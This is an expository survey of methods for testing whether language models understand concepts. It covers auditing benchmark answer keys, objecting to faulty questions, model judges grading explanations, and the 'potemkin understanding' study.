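Agreement among language models is weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement among independent sources. The models learn from overlapping text, often by similar methods, so they can pick up the same misconception. One model can also repeat the same mistake. Wang and colleagues found that when a model gave the same answer in all eight attempts at a question, that answer was wrong 13% to 22% of the time across three medical tests.

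Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images. They used three fairly small models that can read both images and text. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases. The figure was 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the answers, so that they compared one model's answer to a question with the other's answer to a different question.

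Suppose three models are each wrong on 30% of the items, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. All three would then agree on a wrong option in 0.3³ × (1/3)² = 0.3% of cases, or four or five questions out of 1,500. A much higher count would point to faulty keys. But if the models tend to fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong option, they could agree on dozens of wrong answers even with every key correct.

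On 134 MMStar questions, nearly 9% of the test, the three models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, though on 17 of these only two models gave a readable answer. These disagreements with the key were most common in the categories that test visual perception, at 12% to 14%, and least common in mathematics and reasoning, at 4% to 7%. The keys may contain more errors for perception questions, or small models may misread the same details of an image. Only people who look at the images can tell which, so Degtiarev and colleagues call the 134 questions candidates for review rather than errors.

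An earlier version of the audit's software filled gaps in the models' answers with the answer key's option, which wrongly reduced the count of unanimous disagreements from 134 to 12.

Disagreement with the answer key was a much more reliable sign of a wrong key on MMLU because Yue and Vance used four times as many models and a test on which leading models score above 90%. When models rarely miss valid questions, they share few errors that could be mistaken for wrong keys. Such shared errors are more common on harder tests. Degtiarev and colleagues cite earlier evidence that errors also correlate across companies and model sizes, so using models from three companies helps less than one might hope.

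Errors in an answer key can be harder to identify in medicine. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. On 107 questions, none of the models gave the answer in the key, and on 94 of those, at least eight models chose the same answer. One question asks whether the Barthel index, which measures how well stroke patients manage daily activities, is an adequate measure of outcome by itself. The key's answer is yes, but all twelve models answered no. Other missed questions have typing errors in their options, or depend on whether a qualified research finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". For some of these, neither the key nor the models are necessarily wrong.

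### Auditing a key in plain view

A tester can also show a model the question and its recorded answer and ask whether the answer is right. This is closer to what people mean by noticing an error, because the model has to reject a particular answer it is given. Seeing the answer may make the model more likely to agree with it, as happens with other unsupported statements in a prompt, but an instruction to look for errors encourages the model to report some even when there are none.

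In 2024, language models were poor at noticing flawed test items. Gema and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B to label MMLU-Redux items as "ok" or "not ok". With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3 Opus did best, finding 49% of the flawed items. When it could also consult passages from Wikipedia, it found 83%, but most of the items it flagged were sound. These results are now old, and *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a retest by Owen Queen and James Zou of 50 well-known findings about language models, most of which had weakened or disappeared within 15 months of publication.

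Nananukul and Kejriwal tried a much newer auditor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on 612 of their medical questions. They chose the 107 questions that every model had missed, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 controls that all twelve models had answered correctly. The auditor flagged 136 questions, and a second review upheld 125 of them.

| Questions | Audited | Flagged | Upheld | Wrong key | Outdated | Another answer acceptable | Ambiguous |
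|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve | 107 | 68 | 65 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| Leading models disagreed | 445 | 68 | 60 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| Solved by all twelve | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 612 | 136 | 125 | 22 | 3 | 37 | 63 |

The auditor judged that only 22 of the 125 questions had a plainly wrong key. Half of the 125 were ambiguous, and most of the rest had a second acceptable answer. Medical questions evidently go wrong more often because they allow more than one reasonable answer than because someone recorded the wrong letter. Removing all 125 raised the twelve models' scores by two to three points but did not change their ranking.

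The audit also gives some idea of how far to trust models when they disagree with a medical answer key. At least eight models agreed on an answer other than the key's for 94 questions. The auditor found a flaw in 59 of these and reached the models' answer on 45, or about half, compared with at least 61 out of 69 in the MMLU study. The medical study counted agreement among eight models instead of all twelve, and it included some weak ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B.

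No clinician took part in the audit. A model also did the second review, so its agreement with 92% of the flags may partly reflect shared errors. The absence of false alarms on the 60 controls is reassuring, but it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The controls were also easy questions, on which an auditor is least likely to make mistakes.

False alarms matter because most keys are right. In a test of 14,000 items with 2% wrong keys, an auditor that finds 80% of the wrong keys and mistakenly flags 5% of the good ones would flag 224 items correctly and 686 wrongly, so three quarters of its flags would be mistakes. Choosing suspicious items first, as Nananukul and Kejriwal did, considerably increases the share of flags that are correct.

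In November 2026 a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5, the model that audited the medical keys, had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. For *In defense of astrophysics*, Durrett (2026) passed several of the findings to Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist who knew the papers. The first alleged error concerned a paper's claim that its simulations match observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and that the model's proposed correction relied too heavily on a calibration the field generally avoids. Durrett concludes that the model was wrong about many of the 872 errors. Torrey looked at only a few papers he already knew, so the overall share of false findings is unknown, but the episode is a good reason to have experts check a sample of any model's audit.

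A model's verdict that a key is wrong is therefore weak evidence of understanding if it gives no explanation, since a model that rejects keys too readily will sometimes be right by luck. The evidence is stronger if the model also accepts correct keys of the same difficulty, identifies the error and supplies the right answer. For the GDP item, the model should be able to say that the key subtracts the imported goods without first counting them in consumption. A model that meets all of these conditions has most of what a teacher needs to mark an exam without a marking scheme.

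### Objecting to a faulty question

Sometimes no answer is right because the question itself is flawed. The model then has to decline to answer as asked and say why. The usual benchmark format never rewards this, so a model would score higher on the oganesson question by giving the expected answer than by objecting.

The mildest version removes the correct option but lets the model indicate this by choosing, for example, a statement that no other option is correct. When Raman and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1 70B, it often failed to choose that statement. Objecting is harder when the list contains no such statement. The MMLU study includes one natural example, the item with no fully correct option, for which all twelve models chose the same letter. The multiple-choice format practically requires models to choose a letter, so their answers are poor evidence that they failed to see the problem,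 and a fair test must let them reply in their own words.

Questions without options can also contain faults. Zhai and colleagues sort the faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam into five kinds: ambiguous or contradictory wording, a false factual premise, missing information, a conflict with accepted theory, and notation garbled enough to change the meaning. A tester can plant any of these faults to see whether a model detects them, an ability researchers call *premise critique*. Changing one word turns the egg question from the beginning into such a test: "Why does an egg in boiling water cook *faster* on a high mountain?"

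A model that accepts the false premise might explain that thin air lets the water boil sooner, so the egg is done earlier. This sounds competent because the water does boil sooner. A model that understands the matter should object that the egg cooks more slowly. Noticing the false premise requires the same knowledge as answering the original question, but the wording doesn't prompt the model to use it.

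When a question leaves out information needed to answer it, the model should ask for that information. For example, nobody can answer a question about an "equation 16" that isn't included, however much econometrics they know. If a model confidently picks the keyed option anyway, it may have seen the item before, so in this unusual case a correct answer counts against the model.

As with rebuttals, a test that contains only faulty questions rewards a model that objects to everything, so each faulty question should be paired with a sound version. Suppose one model objects to 90 of 100 faulty questions and 40 of their sound versions, while another objects to 75 and 5. The first model catches more faulty questions, but the second is better at telling them apart from sound ones, with a gap of 70 percentage points rather than 50. Some replies mention a doubt and then answer the faulty question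 as if the doubt did not exist. Like hedged answers to a rebuttal, it makes sense to count these separately from clear objections.

A model that fails to object to a false premise may lack the relevant fact, or it may have the fact and still go along with the user. The tester can find out which by asking about the premise directly in a new conversation, for example whether an egg cooks faster or slower on a mountain. If the model answers "faster", it lacks the fact. If it answers "slower" but explained in the earlier conversation why eggs cook faster there, it had the fact and did not apply it.

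## Explaining a concept and grading the explanation

A model that objects to a false premise has to explain what is wrong with it, but testers can also ask for explanations directly. A request for a definition, such as "What is a boiling point?", needs only a sentence or two, while a request for a reason, such as why an egg takes longer to boil on a mountain, needs several connected steps. A third kind of request names an audience, such as a ten-year-old or a physicist, so the model must also judge what that audience already knows.

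A test of concept explanation checks whether the model explains the concept correctly, not whether it accurately reports how it reached its own answer. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025), a survey, uses *faithfulness* to mean how accurately an explanation represents the model's actual decision process. Suppose a model picks B on the egg item because it remembers the item from training, then writes a correct account of pressure and boiling. The account would pass the test even though it misstates why the model picked B. A model could also report truthfully that it had ruled out the other three options, but that would not explain boiling.

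### Why explanations count as evidence

Teachers set written questions because a short written answer can reveal partial knowledge, missing concepts and misconceptions that a multiple-choice answer hides (Zhao and Li, 2026, *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*). A pupil who explains boiling well in their own words has probably understood it, because pupils read only a few explanations and can rarely recite one. A language model has trained on many explanations of boiling and could produce a good one by recombining them, so the same answer is weaker evidence of understanding, especially for standard textbook concepts.

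*Beyond Accuracy*, an August 2026 study of statistical reasoning, shows that models can differ in accuracy but cover similar topics when they explain their answers. Fifteen models answered 73 multiple-choice and 17 written questions and explained each answer. On the multiple-choice questions, Grok 4.3 had the highest accuracy, at 78.1%, and Gemini 2.0 the lowest, at 54.8%. The researchers used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to identify 20 topics in the explanations, such as hypothesis testing and confidence intervals. Nearly all the models wrote about these topics in similar proportions, and the researchers found no evidence that the topics differed between right and wrong answers.

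They conclude that the models differ mainly in how reliably they apply statistical concepts, and much less in which concepts they mention. That is plausible, but topic modelling detects vocabulary and doesn't measure whether a statement is true. It would produce almost the same result for "a larger sample reduces the margin of error" and "a larger sample increases the margin of error". The wording of a question also largely determines the topics of any reply. The safer conclusion is that correct terminology is weak evidence of a correct answer.

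GPT-5 and the small GPT-5.4-nano both scored 67.1%, but their written replies showed that they failed in different ways. GPT-5 answered 9.6% of the questions incorrectly and reached no conclusion on 19.2%, while GPT-5.4-nano answered 26.0% incorrectly and reached no conclusion on 6.8%. Declining to answer earned no credit, but it was sometimes the best response because some questions relied on a result from an earlier question that the models could not see.

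### Explain-Query-Test

A model might write a good explanation without understanding it. One way to check is to ask the model questions about the explanation later. *Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) does this in three steps.

1. A model writes a detailed explanation of a concept, with its background, main principles, applications and examples.
2. The same model turns the explanation into multiple-choice questions, records the correct options, and rewords each question three times.
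3. The model answers every version of every question without seeing the explanation.

The study covered 20 concepts from each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, with 20 questions per concept including rewordings, for a total of 5,600 questions per model. The five models were GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the 405-billion-parameter Llama, all from 2024. In one example, GPT-4o explained graph theory, the mathematics of points and the links between them. It then wrote ten statements about the field, marked five as correct, and later chose the same five.

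Accuracy was often lower than on MMLU-Pro. It dropped a lot in biology and psychology, where the models had done well, and less in law and engineering, where their scores had been lower. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro interpret the gap as evidence of limits in the models' knowledge and reasoning, but the format may explain part of it. When any number of ten options can be correct, there are 1,023 possible answers instead of ten. If only the complete set counts, a model that identifies four of five correct statements gets no credit. Higher scores also normally drop more when two tests are only loosely related, because the best results on one tend to be closer to average on the other.

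The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.361, which the paper calls moderate. Squaring it shows that one score accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro suggest that the method could rank models without outside test questions, but the correlation is too weak for that, especially when the models are only a few points apart.

They measured how much rewording changed the answers with

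consistency = 1 − (number of different answers − 1) / (number of versions).

A model that answers four wordings of the same question scores 1 if all its answers match and 0.25 if all four differ. Most answers stayed the same across wordings, with average scores ranging from 0.85 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.97 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about 1.6 and 1.1 different answers per question.

The main flaw is that each model writes its own questions and answer key. If a model wrongly explains that water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain, writes a question about it and records the wrong answer as correct, it gets full marks for giving that answer again. A model with more knowledge might write harder questions and score lower. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro accept that explanations and questions may contain errors, and present the test as a measure of self-consistency. They also list three possible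 causes of a low score: a poor explanation, a badly written question, or weak reasoning when answering. It would be easier to separate these causes if experts checked the answer keys and every model answered the same questions.

### Explanations for the public and for experts

Other researchers grade the explanation itself. In *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) had ten models each explain 2,194 concepts of mental, physical and social well-being, once for the general public and once for experts. Two model judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored the 43,880 explanations from 1 to 5 on five criteria for each audience. Both sets of criteria included accuracy. The set for the public also included everyday language and practical advice, and the set for experts included depth, criticism of the concept and references to research.

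Accuracy scores fell when the explanations were for experts, from 4.72 to 3.41 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 4.73 to 3.72 for o4-mini. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that models make more factual errors when they write for specialists. They may be right, since a longer technical explanation contains more claims that can be wrong. However, the judges assessed accuracy by comparing each explanation with definitions from Wikipedia and a dictionary, so part of the drop may come from specialist explanations that were correct but departed from those definitions. The judges also agreed less with human annotators on the explanations for experts.

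Most of the other criteria concern how well a text suits its readers. A model can change its style, such as how much everyday language or professional terminology it uses, without knowing more about the concept. Accuracy and depth are closer to what a test of understanding should measure, so an average over all five criteria would mix the two kinds.

### Explanations in a programming course

*Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (Zhang, Pientka and Si, 2026) tested nine models on 50 conceptual questions from a second-year course at McGill University that teaches the programming language OCaml. The questions covered topics such as which part of a program a variable name refers to and how to prove that a program is correct. Each model answered every question five times. Human graders assessed whether each answer showed an understanding of the problem, had a sound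 strategy and was clear and concise, then placed it on a four-level scale. The table shows how often each model reached the top level, next to its result on the course's programming homework.

| Model | Explaining concepts | Writing programs |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 80.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.0% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o | 58.4% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.4% | 58.9% |
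| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.8% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 36.8% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 15.8% |

These percentages are not shares of correct explanations, because the graders put some answers on the second level for being too wordy even when the main point was right. For example, some models asked for one kind of program also supplied a second kind and explained the difference at length. But verbosity alone is unlikely to explain why most models reached the top level only about half as often on advanced questions as on basic ones. The graders noticed that even strong models often wrote correct intermediate steps but failed to combine them into a correct final answer.

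Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the grading could be subjective and that some questions may have been in the models' training data. All nine models are also much less capable than those of late 2026, so the table is more useful for comparing the two tasks than for judging current models.

### Rankings by format

GPT-4o-mini was 18 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash at writing programs and four points ahead at explaining concepts. With only 50 questions, the four-point lead could be chance. Still, the 18-point gap disappeared, which suggests that the two tasks measure partly different abilities. Neither task was multiple-choice. *Beyond Accuracy* gave each of its models both multiple-choice and written questions but left the grading of the 17 written answers to a later study, so it cannot show whether the ranking changes between formats. Even its multiple-choice rankings depended on the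 exam, with Grok 4.3 doing best on a high-school exam and Gemini 3.1 on an introductory college one.

For short factual answers, the evidence is mixed on whether removing the multiple-choice options changes how models compare. Chandak and colleagues found that some models changed rank when the options were removed. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on 150 news questions in both formats and found that its comparisons between models still held without the options, although scores fell by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and 22% for GPT-4o-mini.

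A stable ranking can hide large differences on individual questions. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) tested five commercial models on long audio recordings. When a model had chosen the right option, its written answer to the same question averaged only 53.8 out of 100, compared with 34.1 when it had chosen a wrong one. A random written answer from the first group scored higher than one from the second 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. The options also sometimes misled models. On one item, all five wrote the right answer without seeing the options, but four chose a more dramatic wrong answer when shown them.

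The size of such gaps also depends on the pass mark, the rating a written answer needs to count as correct. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, about 80% of written answers typically received partial marks. As the pass mark rose, written accuracy fell further below multiple-choice accuracy.

### Rubrics and reference answers

A *rubric* lists what an answer must contain and how much each part is worth. Each research question in *FrontierScience* (2026) has a ten-point rubric, with points for specific requirements such as writing down a particular equation. A model succeeds if it earns seven points, so it can pass while missing three points' worth of the reasoning. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a test on a graduate economics exam, a judge separately records whether the final answer is correct, whether the reply contains an explanation,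 whether the reasoning follows a path equivalent to the reference solution, and whether that reasoning supports the answer. The last judgment is valuable for measuring understanding because it exposes correct answers whose reasoning supports a different conclusion.

Another method scores how similar a model's explanation is to an expert's. *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a test of bioengineering knowledge, on which the best model chose the right option 90% of the time. Similarity is a risky substitute for correctness, because a wrong explanation in which water boils at a *higher* temperature on a mountain is very similar to the correct one, and a correct explanation in unusual words may score poorly.

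Model judges can apply a rubric very consistently. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had versions of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and grade one another's answers, producing 3,456 grades. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges accounted for 0.2%. Larger models were no more consistent as judges.

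Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Reliability, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable, was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The judges evidently relied on the official answer far more than on the detailed criteria. If that answer is wrong, they would probably enforce the error just as consistently. No human graded the answers, so the experiment provides much stronger evidence that the judges agree with one another than that they are right.

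### Model judges and human markers

Human examiners also disagree about written answers, so the fair test is whether a model agrees with an examiner as well as a second examiner does. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used 32,534 mock-exam answers by British pupils, each marked by two examiners. It measured agreement on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical marks, and large disagreements count more than small ones.

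| Subject | Two examiners | Best model and the examiners |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Sciences | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The best model in each subject agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. A perfect examiner could do this too. In English, where the two examiners' agreement was 0.65, a marker who always gave the true mark would agree with each of them at about √0.65 = 0.81, if the examiners' errors are independent and agreement behaves like an ordinary correlation. The English result is based on only eight questions. The three researchers work for Medly AI, an education company that supplied the exams.

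In *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three experts score 500 model-written answers to teacher exams. The average score of two model judges ranked the answers much as the experts did, with a correlation of 0.864. But both judges, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 397B, also took the exams, so they graded their own work. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used three judges for law exams and kept the lowest score, which limits how much a judge can help its own answer.

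When human raters cannot check the facts, a model's agreement with them is weaker evidence that it grades well. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) asked people and models to rate explanations of why a system had recommended something. The people preferred a type of explanation whose claims about the user's preferences and the system's workings could not be factually correct. Both groups tended to rate longer explanations higher (correlations of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for models). Lin found no such preference for length when the judges had a rubric.

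### Errors that several judges share

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Zhao and Li tested this on 996 short answers by pupils to science questions, each with an official label. GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen (Alibaba's Qwen) scored every answer three times, from 0 to 4 on each of five criteria, including whether the answer covered the required concepts and related them correctly.

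Scores averaged over three runs were very reliable, at 0.977 or above for every judge. Individual scores varied more, and two runs of GPT gave an answer exactly the same score only 36% of the time, although the average difference was 0.24 points. The judges' scores reflected more than vocabulary. GPT scored a correct answer above an incorrect one about 91% of the time, compared with 74% for a simple count of words shared with the reference answer.

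With a pass mark of 3, the judges agreed with the official labels on 83.0% to 84.5% of the answers. The published error counts imply that only 250 of the 996 answers were officially correct, so a judge that failed every answer would have agreed with the labels 75% of the time. Qianwen failed half of the correct answers and GPT failed 31%, so a pupil's result could depend on which judge marked the answer.

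According to the official labels, all three judges were wrong on the same 89 answers. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on about four. The judges may share misconceptions, or a pass mark of 3 may be too strict for brief but correct answers. Some official labels may also be wrong, and Zhao and Li had no independent teachers to check them. Averaging the three judges' scores gave 156 errors, compared with 154 for GPT alone. The judges disagreed on another 155 answers. If a school sent only those to a teacher, the teacher would not see the other 89.

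## Explaining a concept without being able to use it

A perfect grade for an explanation doesn't show that the model can use the concept. Explain-Query-Test tested for a gap between explaining and using concepts, but each model wrote its own answer key. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) had people and computer programs mark the answers instead, and they report a large gap. They call a model's failure to use a concept it can explain a *potemkin*, after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

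Mancoridis and colleagues open with an example about rhyme. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyming scheme the first and third lines rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. But when asked to supply the last word of the third line in a short poem whose first line ends in "out", it chose "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered that it doesn't. The researchers argue that no person would give this combination of answers, because anyone who could explain the scheme and tell that the words don't rhyme would have picked another word.

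### Interpretations, keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues use "concept" to mean a set of rules for sorting things, such as the rules for what counts as a haiku. Abraham Lincoln's year of birth is a fact, not a concept, because nobody can apply it to new cases.

Let X be the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function

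f: X → {0, 1}

that gives 1 to every text it accepts as valid and 0 to every other text. One interpretation, f*, is correct. Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have, including mistaken ones, and Fₗ is the set that language models can have.

A *keystone* is a minimal set of texts S for which the following holds:

if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A keystone is a minimal set of questions that, among humans, only someone who understands the concept would answer entirely correctly. A model with interpretation f has *potemkin understanding* if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in the keystone but f ≠ f*, where f* is the correct interpretation. Any text x for which f(x) ≠ f*(x) is a potemkin.

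For example, suppose people hold only three views of what a haiku is. Some correctly require lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and some accept any poem of three lines. The table shows which poems count as haiku under each view and which ones an imaginary model judges to be haiku.

| Syllables in the poem | Correct view | "5-8-5" | "Any three lines" | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
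| 5-7-5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5-8-5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4-7-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone by itself, because only people with the correct view reject it. The model also rejects it but accepts the 4-7-5 poem, which is therefore a potemkin. No one holding one of the three human views would give both answers.

### The argument against human exams

The case against testing models with exams written for people has three premises and a conclusion.

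1. An exam contains a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about a concept, so a pass shows understanding only if people who misunderstand the concept would fail.
2. People misunderstand concepts in a small number of patterned ways, and a well-designed exam includes questions that catch them. Someone who believes in 5-8-5 haikus, for instance, will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way.
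3. Language models may misunderstand concepts in ways that people do not.
4. A model may therefore pass the exam without understanding the concept.

The conclusion follows because exam writers had no reason to guard against mistakes that people don't make, but it is only that a pass *may* mislead. Mancoridis and colleagues show that keystones are valid tests for models if Fₗ = Fₕ. It would also be enough if every misunderstanding a model can have were one that some person could have, which is a weaker condition. A model with misunderstandings that no person could have might still fail the exam. Experiments are needed to find out whether exams mislead in practice, and how often.

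Ordinary statistical inference still applies under this argument, so a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on other questions of the same kind. But the model may not be able to do other things that a person with that score could do, such as write a haiku after defining one.

The definitions also assume that a model always gives the same verdict on a given text. A chat model may accept a poem in one conversation and reject it in another, and it then has no interpretation as defined above.

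### Thirty-two concepts and three ways to use them

Mancoridis and colleagues measured the gap using 32 concepts from three domains. Twelve are literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme (a near rhyme). Nine come from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Eleven are psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing something because of what one has already spent on it.

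The keystone for each concept was its definition. Each of seven models defined all 32 concepts, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. When a definition was correct, they tested whether the model could use the concept in three tasks.

- *Classifying*: the model decides whether a given text is an example of the concept.
- *Generating*: the model writes an example that meets extra constraints, for instance an example of a literary technique that involves friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
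- *Editing*: the model changes a text so that it becomes an example of the concept or stops being one.

The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. For classifying, the published rate is twice that share, so a model that guesses "yes" or "no" at random and gets half of the examples wrong has a rate of 1. The table gives both figures for classifying.

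| Model | Classifying, as published | Classifying, share wrong | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.57 | 28.5% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.66 | 33% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
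| Overall | 0.55 | about 27% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Classifying looks like the hardest task in the published column, but the models made fewer errors on it than on the other two. Generating and editing have no 50% chance level, so Mancoridis and colleagues did not double those rates, and 0.40 does mean that 40% of the answers were wrong. It would be a mistake to halve all three columns. (The conference version by Mancoridis and colleagues gives 0.44 as the overall rate for classifying. Its rates for the seven models average 0.55, the figure in the paper's second preprint version.)

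The failures look different when split by domain. The next table averages the seven models' error rates, with the doubling removed.

| Domain | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Models were best at recognising examples from game theory and by far the worst at producing them. With psychological biases it was the other way round. This pattern suggests that the results depend a good deal on how the researchers built and marked each task, because if the failures came only from a poor grasp of the concepts, one would expect the same domain to be hard in every task. The overall rate for editing also mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edited answers.

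DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven models that writes a long chain of thought before answering, had the lowest error rate in classifying but tied for the highest in editing. Its advantage in classifying was clearest in game theory, where a model can check an example by calculation. It misclassified 9% of those examples, while the other models misclassified 18% to 27%.

### Models that reject their own examples

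A model that defines a concept correctly and then misuses it may have a consistent but slightly wrong idea of the concept, or no consistent idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models, the original seven plus o1-mini and o3-mini, to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, each model judged whether its own text was an example. The *incoherence score* is the share of judgments that don't match what the model was asked to write, again doubled so that 1 equals random judgment.

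The table also includes the results of an automatic test that the researchers call a "lower bound" on the potemkin rate.

| Model | Incoherence score | "Lower bound" |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
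| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Overall | 0.22 | 0.62 |

An overall score of 0.22 means that models contradicted themselves on 11% of the texts. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect a deeper incoherence and not just wrong ideas about the concepts. That conclusion fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which contradicted themselves on nearly a third of their texts. In game theory, Claude scored 1.04, no better than chance. The other seven models contradicted themselves on only between 5% and 6% of texts on average (a score of 0.11). DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself on 2% of its texts but misclassified 23.5% of other people's examples, so incoherence cannot account for most of its errors.

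A model's answers can be coherent and still be wrong. *Potemkin Understanding*, Stanford AIMS Lab's public record of responses on the benchmark, includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's example of the pseudocertainty effect, the bias of treating an outcome as certain when it depends on an earlier uncertain step. The example offers a choice between a 25% chance of winning $1,000 and a two-stage game in which the player has a 75% chance of reaching the second stage and then wins $1,000 for certain. Claude wrote that both options have a 25% chance of success and attributed the preference for the two-stage game to the bias. But the two-stage game wins 75% of the time, so preferring it is sensible. Claude later accepted the example as valid, and the record counts that verdict as correct.

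Gemini 2.0 Flash likewise wrote an example of "demanding bias", which is not among the 32 concepts on the published list, and then confirmed that the example fit the term. A model can get a perfect incoherence score by giving a term a consistent but wrong or invented meaning.

Several of the texts in the record also include wording that identifies them as intended examples or non-examples of the concept. If the models judged the texts in this form, they could often find the answer there, which would make the incoherence scores too low. This wording does not always help, however. GPT-4o wrote a sound non-example of iterated dominance and repeatedly called it a non-example in the text, but the record still marks GPT-4o's verdict on it as wrong.

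### Whether the "lower bound" is one

The automatic test needs no human labels and can start from any benchmark. Mancoridis and colleagues used MMLU.

1. The model answers an MMLU question about a concept. If it picks the right option, the test continues.
2. The model writes five new questions that test the same concept, and answers them.
3. It writes a second version of each answer with a subtle error in it.
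4. In new queries, the same model grades the answers. It should accept the original answers and reject the altered ones, and any other verdict counts as a potemkin.

The overall result of 0.62 is again a doubled figure, so about 31% of the verdicts were not the expected ones.

The researchers call this a lower bound because a model that rejects its own answer must have got either the answer or the verdict wrong, and a model that understood the concept would have got both right. The test misses the failure when a model gives a wrong answer and then accepts it, so they conclude that the true rate can only be higher.

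The published example shows a weakness in this reasoning. Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and correctly answered that they are third cousins, since their closest shared ancestors are great-great-grandparents. But Claude then graded this answer as wrong. The test recorded a potemkin because of this grading error, even though Claude had applied the concept correctly to a new case.

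Missing the error in an altered answer is weaker evidence of poor understanding than the slip about cousins, which someone who really understood cousins arguably would not make. The prompt specifies a *subtle* error, and a person can understand a subject well and still overlook one. The alteration may also leave the answer correct, in which case a judge that accepts it is right but the test counts the verdict as a failure. In addition, the grading prompt allows a verdict of "correct" only if the answer and all its reasoning are completely correct, so a strict judge could reject a right answer for one loose sentence.

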